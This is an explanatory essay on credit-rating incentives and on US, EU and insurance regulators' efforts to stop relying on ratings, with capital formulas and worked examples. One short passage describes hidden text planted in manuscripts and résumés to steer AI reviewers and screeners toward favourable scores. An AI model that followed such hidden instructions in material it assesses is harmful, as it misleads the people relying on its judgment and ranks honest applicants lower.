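Payment and regulation probably combine to inflate ratings. In Opp and colleagues' model, the rule makes a high grade valuable, and the issuer's fee gives the agency a share of that value. Payment alone doesn't explain the timing of the mortgage ratings' failure, because the large agencies had already charged issuers for more than thirty years. But if an agency earned the same whatever grade it gave, a rule would give it no financial reason to inflate grades.

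### Loans that get dearer after a downgrade

A private contract can have the same effect on ratings as a regulation. In some bank loans, the interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion credit agreement that Disney signed in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A did not change the rate, but a further downgrade to A− added 0.01 percentage points, or up to $225,000 a year. Disney pays the agency that decides on the downgrade.

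Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that rating agencies are more hesitant to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. They tested this using contracts in which the interest rate rises by uneven steps as the credit rating falls. An increase of one standard deviation in the cost made a downgrade 26% less likely in any given quarter. Agencies were most reluctant when their own rating determined the interest rate, particularly for clients who could bring them more business.

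Companies that expect to do well may be more willing to sign such loans, which could produce the same result. The researchers therefore compared the same loan at different times after its terms were fixed, and the effect remained. It also remained after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles from the agencies. The effect wasn't limited to borrowers near the investment-grade line, where agencies might have held back to keep investors from being forced to sell.

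This is some of the best evidence that attaching a consequence to a rating changes the rating. The effect was about as strong in 2016 as in 2001, although by then S&P and Moody's had paid large settlements to the US government over their mortgage ratings and promised to keep business concerns out of their decisions.

### Buyers who stop doing their own analysis

The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged about 6% more over the base rate for each standard deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade, and they were more likely to sell the loans with the worst conflicts, and sold them sooner. The funds that bought the loans were less careful, and much of the extra yield had disappeared a year after the loan was made.

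Something similar happened in the mortgage market. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, found that prices followed ratings closely even after controlling for many details of the bonds and loans. Differences in ratings predicted defaults much less well than they predicted prices, so investors were giving the ratings too much weight.

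Some buyers did not rely on the credit rating alone. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found that in 2004–06 investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. The investors apparently suspected that rating agencies favoured their biggest customers.

Soroushian writes that some companies used ratings to replace their own evaluation of securities. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such companies have forgotten how to evaluate securities or prefer not to. Coffee points out that competition pushes fund managers to save on expensive research when they can get a rating for free. Many managers also like generous ratings, because these let them hold riskier bonds with higher yields and give them a defence if a purchase goes wrong.

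In either case, inflated ratings become harder to detect. An agency that relaxes its standards risks its reputation only if someone else examines the bonds, and a buyer without analysts will learn of the change when bonds default.

### Gaming an AI screener

Graders inflate grades only if they earn more from high ones, which isn't the case with many AI tools. Most benefit claimants and job applicants, like Kentucky's defendants, neither choose the model nor pay for it. They still want a good score, but they can only influence what goes into the model.

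In 2010 the New York Attorney General was reportedly investigating eight banks over claims that they had manipulated the ratings of mortgage bonds they issued, in part by reverse-engineering the rating agencies' models and misreporting the loans. Some had allegedly used former agency employees to do it.

Language models can be manipulated in a new way, because they can mistake text they are supposed to assess for instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research manuscripts from 14 institutions. The instructions, in white or tiny type that a human reader would miss, typically told an AI reviewer to be positive. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. Job applicants do something similar. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told the *New York Times* in 2025 that it was finding hidden text in about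 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI.

These figures count only the attempts that someone noticed, so they are little help in estimating how often the trick works. An employer can also block the crudest version by stripping out the formatting before the model reads the file. Applicants who fill a résumé with phrases they expect to raise their score are harder to deal with, because they hide nothing and some of what they write may be true. If enough people do this, a high score partly measures how well an applicant guessed which phrases raise it, and honest applicants rank lower.

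### Shopping for a model

When an employer or a public office buys a scoring tool, the buyer puts pressure on the supplier. An office that wants to grant fewer benefits has a reason to choose the harsher of two tools, which gives a supplier who wants the contract a reason to offer a harsh one. The resulting bias could hurt the person scored, whereas the bias favors the borrower when the borrower pays for a rating.

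Credit ratings paid for by investors are a closer parallel here than those paid for by issuers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that people who rate companies for investors lean towards the grade that suits their client's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. A rejected job applicant usually can't see their score and has no comparable group to scrutinise it for them.

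A buyer has plenty of room to choose among tools. The two admissions models were similarly accurate but disagreed about most applicants, so an office could pick the one that favoured the applicants it preferred and defend the choice as accurate. Outsiders rarely learn which tools a buyer tried and turned down. Choosing a tool separately for each case, as mortgage lenders may soon do with credit scores, would be more like rating shopping.

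### Skills that fade without practice

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* directly measured doctors' skill before and after they got used to an AI tool that spots growths during colonoscopies. Doctors at the four Polish centres studied still did some examinations without the tool. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4%.

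The study was observational, so other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. It also covered only 19 doctors, all experienced. Still, a drop of six percentage points is large for people who had each done thousands of these examinations.

No law or contract made the doctors accept the tool's advice. Regular use may have been enough to cause this loss, whereas rating inflation requires somebody to gain from the grade. The loss also differs from what happened among investors, who could save money by never hiring analysts. A hospital or benefits office usually starts with trained staff and keeps them to check the software, but they may gradually get worse at checking it. If South, the invented office that follows its tool, switched the tool off after a month, its officials would probably go back to reading the files,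 but after ten years, some of them might never have decided a case without it.

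## The attempt to take credit ratings out of regulation

By 2010, US financial regulators had relied on credit ratings for so long that few of their staff had ever written a capital rule without them. That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis, which ordered them to stop. Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to find each mention of credit ratings in its regulations. The agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute a standard of creditworthiness that it considered appropriate. A companion section deleted references to ratings from several statutes.

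The idea had support from both parties. Two Republican congressmen, Scott Garrett and Spencer Bachus, proposed it, and the Democrat Barney Frank helped draft the final wording. Garrett later said that investors had come to rely too much on the agencies because the government required ratings, and had stopped doing their own research.

Mollengarden, in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, argues that the remedy didn't fit this diagnosis. If investors rely on ratings too much, some lesser reliance must be reasonable, yet Congress banned every reference to ratings in agency rules. He also doubts that a law can make people think for themselves. None of the five agencies whose new rules he compares tried to stop firms from consulting ratings. Section 939A therefore dealt with the incorporation of ratings into rules and left mechanistic reliance to disappear by itself.

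### Thirteen years of rewriting

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Ratings* (2011) listed 46 references in the Board's own regulations, most of them in capital requirements. Other agencies had their own lists, and they interpreted the order in different ways. These are some of the changes that Mollengarden found:

| Regulator | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | A foreign bank holding customers' money needs over $1 billion of capital or a rating in the top two categories | The bank needs over $1 billion of capital |
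| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Certain deposits of foreign banks must be investment grade | The issuer must have "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions should consider reports from recognised rating agencies | They should consider "external assessments of creditworthiness" |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Certain debt must be investment grade | The debt must be "investment quality" |
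| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Short-term company debt that foreign banks pledge must have one of the top two ratings | No change by 2017 |

The futures regulator removed the rating from its two-part test and kept the other part. The credit union regulator changed little, since a report from Moody's counts as an external assessment. The FDIC had proposed new wording in 2016 but had not yet adopted it.

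The SEC took five years to revise its rule for money market funds. In 1983 it had required both a high rating and a finding by the fund's directors that the investment carried minimal credit risk, because it didn't fully trust either check alone. The 2015 version kept only the directors' finding. Directors now have to consider the issuer's finances, its sources of cash, its competitive position and its ability to repay in very bad conditions. Funds must still report some ratings to the SEC, and they may still treat a downgrade as a warning sign.

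In June 2023 the SEC amended Regulation M, which restricts banks from buying a security while they are selling a new issue of it, because their purchases could push up the price. Bonds rated investment grade had been exempt. For ordinary corporate bonds, the bank leading the sale must now use a credit-risk model to estimate the chance that the issuer will default within a year, and the bond is exempt if the estimate is below 0.055%. A commissioner called this the agency's final step in carrying out section 939A (SEC, 2023).

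The amended rule still has a cut-off, and whether a bond meets it still depends on an outside judgment. But that judgment now comes from software, and the bank can choose among commercially or publicly available models. A bank with two suitable models could use the one that gives the lower figure, much as an issuer can shop for a rating. The bank has to keep a written record of the calculation, so an SEC examiner could at least check the arithmetic.

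### Defining a safe borrower in words

Soroushian sorts the replacements for ratings into definitions, regulators' models and classifications by other third parties. Definitions are the most common. Under the Comptroller's definition, an issuer has adequate capacity to pay if "the risk of default by the obligor is low" and full repayment on time is expected. Mollengarden points out that this comes close to saying an issuer is creditworthy if it is likely to repay.

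When a rule uses a definition instead of a credit rating, the bank must do the analysis itself, and its supervisor can reject the result. The bank has a reason to overstate the quality of its investments, so this works only if supervisors can recognise a bad analysis and have time to look for one. Two banks may also reach opposite conclusions about the same bond, whereas under the old rule both would have looked up the same grade.

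Definitions are also too coarse for setting capital requirements. David Wilson, the Comptroller's chief national bank examiner, told Congress in 2011 that it was hard to write definitions precise enough to sort assets into bands, as the Basel accord had done. The credit union regulator tried using "adequate capacity" and "very strong capacity", but a credit union might struggle to tell which described a particular bond.

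US regulators eventually gave all corporate bonds the same risk weight of 100%. A bank therefore needs $8 million of capital for a $100 million bond whether the company is rated AA or B. Under Basel II, the two bonds would have required $1.6 million and $12 million. The single weight ended the regulatory reward for a high grade, which removed one reason to inflate grades. However, it also brought back the weakness of the first Basel accord, which rewarded banks for choosing riskier borrowers.

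### A formula instead of a grade

A single band would have been dangerous for securitisations, in which investors buy slices, or tranches, of a pool of loans. Two tranches of the same pool can carry very different risks. Bank regulators therefore wrote a formula for securitisations, the Simplified Supervisory Formula Approach, which calculates the capital requirement from facts about the pool and the tranche.

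The calculation starts with G, the capital that a bank would need if it held the loans directly, as a share of their value. For ordinary company loans G is 0.08. The formula then adjusts for W, the share of the loans in serious trouble, mainly those at least 90 days behind on payments:

K = (1 − W) × G + 0.5 × W

In effect, the formula requires capital equal to half the value of each troubled loan. The tranche's position is given by A, the share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche loses anything, and D, the share at which the tranche is wiped out. Any part of a tranche below K needs a dollar of capital for every dollar invested. For a tranche that lies wholly above K, the capital needed per dollar is:

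S = p × K × (e^(−(A − K)/(pK)) − e^(−(D − K)/(pK))) / (D − A)

Here e is about 2.718, and p is 0.5 for an ordinary securitisation and 1.5 for one built out of other securitisations. The requirement falls steadily for tranches further from the first losses, at a rate set by p. With p at 0.5, the capital for all the tranches together is about one and a half times what the loans would need if a bank held them directly. The regulators also set a minimum risk weight of 20%, so S can't be less than 0.016.

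Suppose a pool contains $1 billion of company loans, all paying on time, so K is 0.08. A $50 million middle tranche takes the losses between 10% and 15% of the pool. The two exponents are −0.5 and −1.75, so the terms in the brackets are 0.607 and 0.174. Multiplying their difference by 0.04 and dividing by 0.05 gives an S of about 0.346. The bank needs $17.3 million of capital for this tranche, equivalent to a risk weight of 433%.

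| Tranche | Size | Capital if all loans are paying | Capital if 4% are in serious trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% of losses | $100 million | $95.7 million | $99.9 million |
| Losses from 10% to 15% | $50 million | $17.3 million | $29.2 million |
| Losses above 15% | $850 million | $13.6 million | $16.1 million |

Under the Federal Reserve's old rules, an asset-backed security rated AAA or AA had a risk weight of 20%, and one rated BB had a weight of 200%. For the safest tranche, the formula requires $13.6 million of capital, the same as a AAA rating would have required. The middle tranche would have needed only $8 million with a BB rating, less than half of what the formula requires.

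The formula has some advantages over a rating. Nobody pays the regulators for a better answer, and anyone with the data can check the result. The requirement also rises gradually instead of jumping between bands. In the example, each additional percentage point of troubled loans adds about $3 million to the requirement for the middle tranche.

But the formula uses very little information about the loans. A pool of loans to strong companies and a pool of loans to weak ones get the same K as long as everyone is paying. When the weak companies start missing payments, the requirement rises, but by then the bank may find it hard to raise capital. Soroushian suggests adding forecasts, such as those for local unemployment and house prices. He also warns that banks have a strong incentive to game a regulator's model, as they gamed the rating agencies' models before the crisis. For example, an issuer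 who knows that the formula counts only missed payments could choose loans likely to fail later rather than sooner.

### Borrowing a classification made for something else

For loans to foreign governments and banks, US regulators replaced ratings with country risk classifications from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD uses these classifications to set the minimum premiums that governments' export-credit agencies charge for insuring trade. They mainly cover the risk that a country will stop money from leaving, or that war or a similar disaster will prevent payment.

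The OECD says its classifications "are not sovereign risk classifications" and that nobody should compare them with agencies' ratings of governments. US regulators acknowledged the classifications' limitations but called them "a reasonable alternative to credit ratings". The classifications were at least public and free, and borrowers didn't pay for them.

US regulators replaced credit ratings, which were opinions about the relevant risk, with official OECD classifications that measure something else. This affects how much capital banks must hold. The OECD doesn't classify its high-income members, and the US rule gives an OECD country without a classification a risk weight of 0% unless it has recently defaulted. A bank can therefore lend to the Italian government without holding any risk-based capital against the loan, even when the agencies rate Italy only a notch or two above speculative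 grade.

Regulators considered alternatives to agency ratings. Credit spreads react to bad news faster than ratings do, but a capital rule based on them would require every bank to hold more capital during a panic. Rules could also have relied on banks' internal ratings, but a bank that grades its own loans has an even clearer conflict of interest than an agency, and small banks often have no internal rating system. According to Kruck, hardly anyone in financial policy wanted a public rating agency, because it would be expensive and open to political pressure.

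### Why reliance survived

Seven years after the Act, Partnoy concluded that it had largely failed, partly because Congress had left some references to ratings in federal law. Projects seeking certain highway and water loans still needed investment-grade ratings from two agencies. Similar provisions remained in laws on railways, pensions and rural electricity.

The federal agencies had also missed references, and some had added new ones. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and internet companies, adopted a rule on letters of credit with a minimum bank rating of BBB−. The commission may not have meant to defy Congress. An official who needs a quick way to describe a sound bank will probably use a credit rating because everybody understands it.

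Section 939A didn't apply to state law or foreign rules either. California still required the highest short-term rating for some of its borrowing, and the Basel standards still used ratings in countries that allowed them. A bank that stopped using ratings in its American calculations might still need them for its subsidiary in Frankfurt.

Partnoy considers investors' own habits perhaps the most important reason that reliance on ratings persisted. Los Angeles County, West Virginia and the University of Miami all had investment policies with minimum ratings. In late 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, went further and named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as its only authorised agencies. Bond funds also kept ratings in their mandates. Federal regulators had not written these references, so they could not delete them.

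His example of success is the supervision of smaller banks. The FDIC told them to judge for themselves whether a borrower was likely to repay, and to investigate more thoroughly when a security was complex, risky or large. A bank may still consult a rating, but it must also consider and document other evidence. It must make the final decision itself, even if it buys data and analysis from outsiders. The credit union regulator similarly suggested sources such as credit spreads, default statistics and securities research.

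This guidance gave banks an alternative to looking up the rating, which a new definition alone did not. But Partnoy relies on the guidance itself as evidence and doesn't show how banks behaved afterwards. A small bank might still look up the rating, copy a few figures into a file and buy the same bond as before. Supervisors could find out whether this happens by checking how often a bank's own assessment leads it to reject a bond with a good rating or buy one with a poor rating.

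### Experts who refused to be quoted

Congress also tried to make rating agencies legally responsible for their ratings. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over false statements in the documents for a new security, including statements by experts such as auditors. An expert must consent to being quoted and can avoid liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for its view. Dodd-Frank repealed SEC Rule 436(g), which had exempted recognised rating agencies from both the consent requirement and the liability.

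The agencies had warned that they would stop providing ratings on these terms, and they now refused to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses. For many companies this was only inconvenient, but the SEC's own rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose ratings in the prospectus if the sale depended on them. These issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, so part of the market for car loans and other consumer debt was about to close.

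On 22 July 2010, the day after the President signed the Dodd-Frank Act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company in a letter that it could leave the ratings out of its prospectus. The letter was supposed to expire in January 2011, but the SEC extended the relief indefinitely. The agencies kept rating the securities and investors kept reading the ratings, but section 11 did not apply to the ratings because they no longer appeared in the prospectus.

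Partnoy writes that private companies refused to comply with the law and that the SEC gave in. The claim that they refused to comply is too strong, because the Act did not oblige anyone to consent to being quoted. Auditors do accept the liability that comes with consent, but they can't easily refuse, since a company needs audited accounts to sell securities to the public. The SEC could have kept its disclosure rule and waited to see whether any agency would eventually consent, but it chose not to while credit markets were still weak.

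A related reform also changed little. Companies generally may not give important information to selected investors before they publish it, but an exemption had let them share it with rating agencies. Dodd-Frank ordered the SEC to remove the exemption. When asked about this at a congressional hearing, the head of Moody's had said that his company could manage without it. The SEC removed the exemption but noted that companies could still share information with anyone who agreed to keep it confidential. The agencies' contracts included such agreements, so they could still receive the information.

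### Ratings as protected opinions

When investors sue, agencies argue that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public interest, protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A federal appeals court sided with Moody's on such grounds in 1999, after a Colorado school district complained about an unfavourable comment on its bonds. The argument has some force in that case, since it's hard to see why Moody's should be barred from saying that a school district's finances look shaky when a newspaper may say so.

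The argument is weaker when an agency helps to design a security and grades it for a few buyers. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley*, investors sued over Cheyne Finance, a failed investment vehicle. An S&P analyst had written to a colleague that there was "no science behind" some of the figures. An opinion can deceive people if the person giving it doesn't believe it, and Judge Shira Scheindlin held that a jury could find that the ratings were misleading and that the agencies had not believed them.

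She also suggested that the First Amendment might have protected the ratings if the agencies had distributed them widely. On that view, a rating that thousands of investors rely on could have more protection than one shown to a dozen. The parties settled for a reported $225 million, so no jury decided the case. CalPERS, which had lost money on similar investments, later settled with S&P for $125 million and with Moody's for $130 million. Partnoy, who advised the investors in the Abu Dhabi case, thinks such cases are too expensive and unusual to make the agencies careful.

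Congress tried to weaken the rating agencies' defence that they only express opinions by declaring in Dodd-Frank that their work is "fundamentally commercial in character", like that of auditors and securities analysts. Partnoy judged in 2017 that the defence could still succeed, depending on the facts. The agencies have therefore been able to benefit from rules that treated their grades as measurements every bank had to use, while telling courts that the grades were merely opinions.

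### Did the ratings get worse?

Partnoy cites a 2015 study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, who compared corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank. After the Act, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning low grades for companies that did not default. Investors also learned less from downgrades than before.

The three researchers blame the Act. An agency that fears lawsuits and penalties for rating too high can protect itself by lowering all its ratings a little. A downgrade may then reflect only the agency's caution, so investors pay less attention to it. If this is right, holding agencies more accountable can make their ratings less useful.

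Partnoy doubts this explanation. He argues that the agencies were hardly more accountable in practice, since the SEC had spared them from liability as experts. Without the threat of liability, they had no need to investigate carefully, so he isn't surprised that their ratings were less informative to investors.

The direction of the change counts against him, because a careless agency that still wanted to please its clients would have graded too high. Fear of the new liability explains the lower grades better, and agencies could well have been afraid in 2010 even if the liability later had little effect. But the agencies had just been through the worst embarrassment in their history, and might have become stricter without any new law. The economy was also recovering, so fewer companies defaulted and a cautious grade was more likely to look like a false warning. Comparing the years before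 and after the Act can't easily separate these causes.

### The slower course abroad

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the large economies coordinate financial regulation, published its own principles in October 2010. It asked authorities to remove references to ratings "wherever possible", but only once they had a safe alternative. It also said banks and investors should learn to make their own credit assessments. In a 2012 roadmap, the FSB said the two efforts had to proceed together. Firms have little reason to build up their own analysis while rules reward them for using ratings, but removing the ratings isn't safe until firms can do the analysis.

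The European Union followed this approach in a 2013 regulation. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) contrasts it with the American one. Section 939A required agencies to remove every reference, even if they had found nothing better. The EU told its authorities to look for references that might cause mechanistic reliance, and set 2020 as the date for deleting ratings from EU law, provided that suitable alternatives had been found by then. The European Commission cited the American difficulties as a reason not to hurry.

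Nobody found an alternative that satisfied the EU. De Pascalis lists what participants in the American debate wanted from a new standard. It had to distinguish degrees of risk, work consistently across different kinds of debt, adjust promptly to news, cope with new financial products and be simple enough for a small bank. The participants recognised that this list fairly described credit ratings, but regulators wanted a standard without the ratings' conflicts of interest and mistakes.

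In 2014 the Basel Committee also proposed basing the risk weight of a company loan on the company's revenue and debt instead of its rating. Banks and others objected that these two figures were a poor guide to risk. A year later the committee brought ratings back, but required banks to do their own analysis as well. EU capital rules that took effect in January 2025 still base the risk weights of loans to rated companies on their ratings.

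Central banks still turned readily to ratings during the pandemic. In spring 2020 the Federal Reserve set up an emergency programme to buy company bonds. It needed a quick way to exclude companies that had already been in trouble, so it required a rating of at least BBB− on 22 March. A company downgraded below that level after 22 March could still qualify if its rating remained at BB− or above. The European Central Bank similarly kept accepting many bonds as collateral if they had met its minimum rating on 7 April and their ratings did not later fall too far.

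Both central banks used the agencies' past opinions while limiting the effect of new ones. This prevented a wave of downgrades from cutting companies off from help just when they needed it, as rating triggers had done to AIG. The same approach could soften other rules and contracts, but only if someone has the authority to decide which date's ratings apply.

### The 2026 capital proposals

In the United States, the substitutes for credit ratings have lasted. On 19 March 2026 the three federal bank regulators proposed another overhaul of capital requirements, described in the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026). According to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), they also withdrew stricter proposals from 2023. The 2023 plan would have applied in full to banks with at least $100 billion of assets. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) puts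 the new threshold at $700 billion.

RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would lower the risk weight for company loans from 100% to 95% for most other banks. The capital needed for a $100 million loan would fall from $8 million to $7.6 million. Sixteen years after section 939A, the basic American rule for these banks would still require the same capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a weak one.

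The securitisation formula would survive too. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) notes that p would stay at 0.5. The 2023 plan would have raised it to 1, which would increase the capital for the middle tranche in the earlier example from $17.3 million to about $29 million if everything else stayed the same. When a rating determined the requirement, an issuer who wanted a lower requirement had to persuade an agency, whereas banks can now lobby the regulators over a single number that affects every securitisation. That lobbying is at least partly public, because regulators have to publish their proposals and invite comments.

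According to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), the Federal Reserve Board was due to vote on final rules on 10 December 2026.

### Why power is easier to give than to take back

Kruck has a general explanation for why regulators found it much easier to start using ratings than to stop. He expects a private judge to be harder to remove the more power it had before the regulator began to use it, the more authority the regulator gave it, and the longer the arrangement lasted. Rating agencies rank high on all three. They already had a reputation in 1931, hundreds of rules came to cite them, and regulators relied on them for decades.

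The mechanism is partly practical, because a regulator that can use someone else's grades has no reason to train its own analysts, and after thirty years it has none. It also works through habit and belief, since investors take official use as a sign that ratings are trustworthy, and once everybody uses them, each investor has to care about ratings because the others do. In Kruck's hypothetical example, a regulator gives an agency ten units of power and the agency uses them over 25 years to gain a hundred more, so taking back the original ten makes little difference.

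Partnoy adds that closer supervision can backfire. Dodd-Frank created an office within the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year, which may reassure investors that someone is checking the ratings. In 2015 the office reported that one of the larger agencies had repeatedly used incorrect methods for mortgage securities, but didn't name it. Partnoy asked for the names under freedom of information law and the SEC refused, so investors couldn't tell which agency's ratings to avoid.

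A simpler explanation is that ratings persist because they are useful. The Federal Reserve Board pointed out that investors had used them for decades before bank regulators did. Ratings reduce thousands of pages of accounts to a symbol that a pension trustee can understand. Moody's told the SEC in 2003 that it could carry on well if regulators stopped using ratings. It would have been unwise to say this if its business had depended mainly on selling regulatory licences.

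The agencies' success after 2010 has at least two possible explanations. Moody's revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015, and its shares rose about 355% between the signing of Dodd-Frank and January 2017, against 112% for the S&P 500 index of large companies. Partnoy sees this as a sign that the regulatory licence survived. But ratings would also have sold well in those years if they were simply useful, because low interest rates encouraged companies to issue bonds.

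Evidence from investment funds is mixed. Money market funds mostly dropped their references to recognised agencies after the SEC changed its rule, while other bond funds chose to keep theirs. The usefulness of ratings explains that choice well, but so does Kruck's theory, because he counts a private judge's expertise as one source of its power. Almost any reason for the agencies' survival fits his theory, which makes it hard to disprove.

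A better test would reverse the study of DBRS's recognition by examining bonds after a rule stopped citing ratings. If investors had been paying for the regulatory licence, the benefit of a higher grade should have shrunk for bonds whose buyers no longer faced a ratings-based rule and stayed the same for bonds whose buyers still did. If they had been paying for information, the rule change should have made little difference to either group.

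Kruck's conditions also help explain why some governments have dropped algorithmic tools so easily. Neither Poland's profiling tool nor the Home Office's tagging tool had a reputation or any users outside its own office, so nothing kept either going once that office lost interest. FICO scores are more like credit ratings, because private lenders across the United States use them and would probably continue to even if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac removed every mention of them from their guides.

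An office tool can still become hard to give up if the staff who could do the work without it have left or lost the skill. The FSB's advice to build up one's own judgment before removing someone else's applies here too, and it is easier to follow while those people are still in the office.

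## Insurance regulators' replacement of ratings with commissioned models

The states, not the federal government, supervise American insurers, so section 939A did not require anyone to remove credit ratings from insurers' capital rules. State regulators kept ratings for most bonds, but in 2009 they replaced those for mortgage securities with a model they commissioned. Insurers then held some bonds under each method in the same years, so researchers can compare the two methods more directly than they can for banks.

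### From a letter grade to a capital charge

State regulators develop capital rules together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which puts each bond in one of six classes. Under a rule that NAIC adopted in 2004, a bond with a current rating from an accepted agency is "filing exempt". The insurer doesn't have to submit it to NAIC's analysts, because the rating converts directly into a class. The class sets the charge, which is the capital the insurer needs as a percentage of the bond's book value (its value in the insurer's accounts). Life insurers faced these charges in 2009:

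| NAIC class | Agency ratings | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAA to A− | 0.4% |
| 2 | BBB+ to BBB− | 1.3% |
| 3 | BB+ to BB− | 4.6% |
| 4 | B+ to B− | 10% |
| 5 | CCC+ to CCC− | 23% |
| 6 | CC and below | 30% |

A life insurer with a $100 million bond needed $400,000 of capital if the bond was rated A− and $10 million if it was rated B. Property insurers needed less capital than life insurers for the lower-rated bonds. Regulators may intervene when an insurer's equity falls below twice its total capital requirement, and must take control when it falls below 0.7 times, according to *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013).

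Each agency also supplies the table that converts its grades into NAIC's classes. NAIC (2026) admits to "blind reliance" on these tables, because it has no procedure for checking whether one agency's BBB means the same as another's. More than 152,000 securities depended on agency ratings in 2024.

### How a model replaced the rating

By mid-2009, rating agencies had often raised their loss estimates for residential mortgage securities to twenty times the original figure and had cut nearly 70% of the securities first rated AAA to speculative grade. According to NAIC's *Structured Securities Project*, the conversion tables would have raised life insurers' charges for mortgage securities from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion.

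The NAIC asked for bids to assess roughly 18,000 residential mortgage securities. Twenty firms applied, and the NAIC chose the asset manager Pimco after comparing how the four finalists valued individual securities. In 2010 it hired BlackRock, another asset manager, to assess commercial mortgage securities, and in 2015 BlackRock took over Pimco's work.

The regulators first choose several scenarios for the economy and property prices and give each a probability. In 2009 they used five, and gave the central one a probability of 50%. The asset manager then models how much of its principal each security would lose in each scenario. It discounts these losses and averages them, weighted by the regulators' probabilities, to get an expected loss. If that is 12% of the face value, the security has an "intrinsic value" of 88 cents on the dollar.

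NAIC compares this figure with the value in the insurer's books:

Gap = (book value − intrinsic value) / book value

The gap determines the class, with cut-offs halfway between neighbouring charges. For a life insurer, a gap of up to 0.85% means class 1, up to 2.95% class 2, up to 7.3% class 3, up to 16.5% class 4 and up to 26.5% class 5. A security with no expected loss goes into class 1 whatever its book value.

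### The same bond in two insurers' books

In an invented example, two life insurers, Alder and Birch, each own $100 million of the same mortgage bond. Its rating has fallen to CCC, and the model gives an expected loss of 12%. Alder still records the bond at face value, while Birch has written it down to $90 million.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | $100 million | $90 million |
| Intrinsic value | $88 million | $88 million |
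| Gap | 12% | 2.2% |
| Class | 4 | 2 |
| Capital needed under the new method | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Capital needed under the CCC rating | $23 million | $20.7 million |

Birch needs much less capital because its write-down has already reduced its equity by $10 million. Regulators wanted to avoid "double jeopardy", their term for making an insurer hold capital against a loss it has already recorded.

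But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected. If the bond eventually loses 40% of its face value, Birch will lose another $30 million, while the rule required it to hold $1.2 million in capital against the bond. An insurer that had just bought the bond for $90 million would have the same low requirement without having recorded any earlier loss.

Becker and Opp compare two bonds that both sell for half their face value. One is certain to repay half. The other repays everything if the economy does well and nothing if it does badly, with equal odds. Both have an expected loss of 50%, so a life insurer that records either at its purchase price needs capital of only 0.4% of that price. This would be reasonable for an insurer with hundreds of unrelated risky bonds, because gains and losses would mostly cancel out, but mortgage securities tend to lose value together.

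### What insurers did with the relief

By 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, according to Becker and Opp. Under the old method they would have needed $19.36 billion.

The model's estimates contained some information that ratings and market prices lacked, but overall they predicted defaults no better than ratings did. They followed market prices closely and usually implied a slightly higher value than the market did. Since accounting rules made insurers write many of these securities down to market prices, a security's book value was often below the intrinsic value implied by the model, so there was no shortfall and the security went into class 1.

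More than 10% of the residential securities that the new method put in class 1 defaulted within three years, compared with less than 1% of those that the old method would have put there based on their ratings. This comparison makes the new method look somewhat worse than it was, because an insurer that records a bond at half its face value may not lose anything further when the bond defaults.

Insurers also changed what they bought. Becker and Opp compared new commercial mortgage securities with corporate bonds, whose charges still depended on ratings:

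| Share of insurers' new purchases rated investment grade | Two years before the change | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial mortgage securities | 92.5% | 47.0% |
| Corporate bonds | 91.3% | 89.1% |

The earlier figure rests on few deals because the market for commercial mortgage securities had almost closed in 2009, and riskier securities might have become easier to find since then. But insurers also bought a larger share of each risky issue than before, replacing other investors such as mutual funds. The shift was strongest among insurers with little spare capital, as one would expect if the capital rule caused it.

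Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, followed insurers until 2015 and found that the reform mainly affected securities they already owned. After the reform, insurers became less likely to sell mortgage securities when an agency downgraded them, but no less likely to sell other downgraded bonds. The speculative-grade share of their mortgage securities rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share among their other bonds stayed near 5%. By then mortgage securities made up about 8% of insurers' bonds but 40% of their speculative-grade bonds. New purchases added little to total risk because few new mortgage securities came to market.

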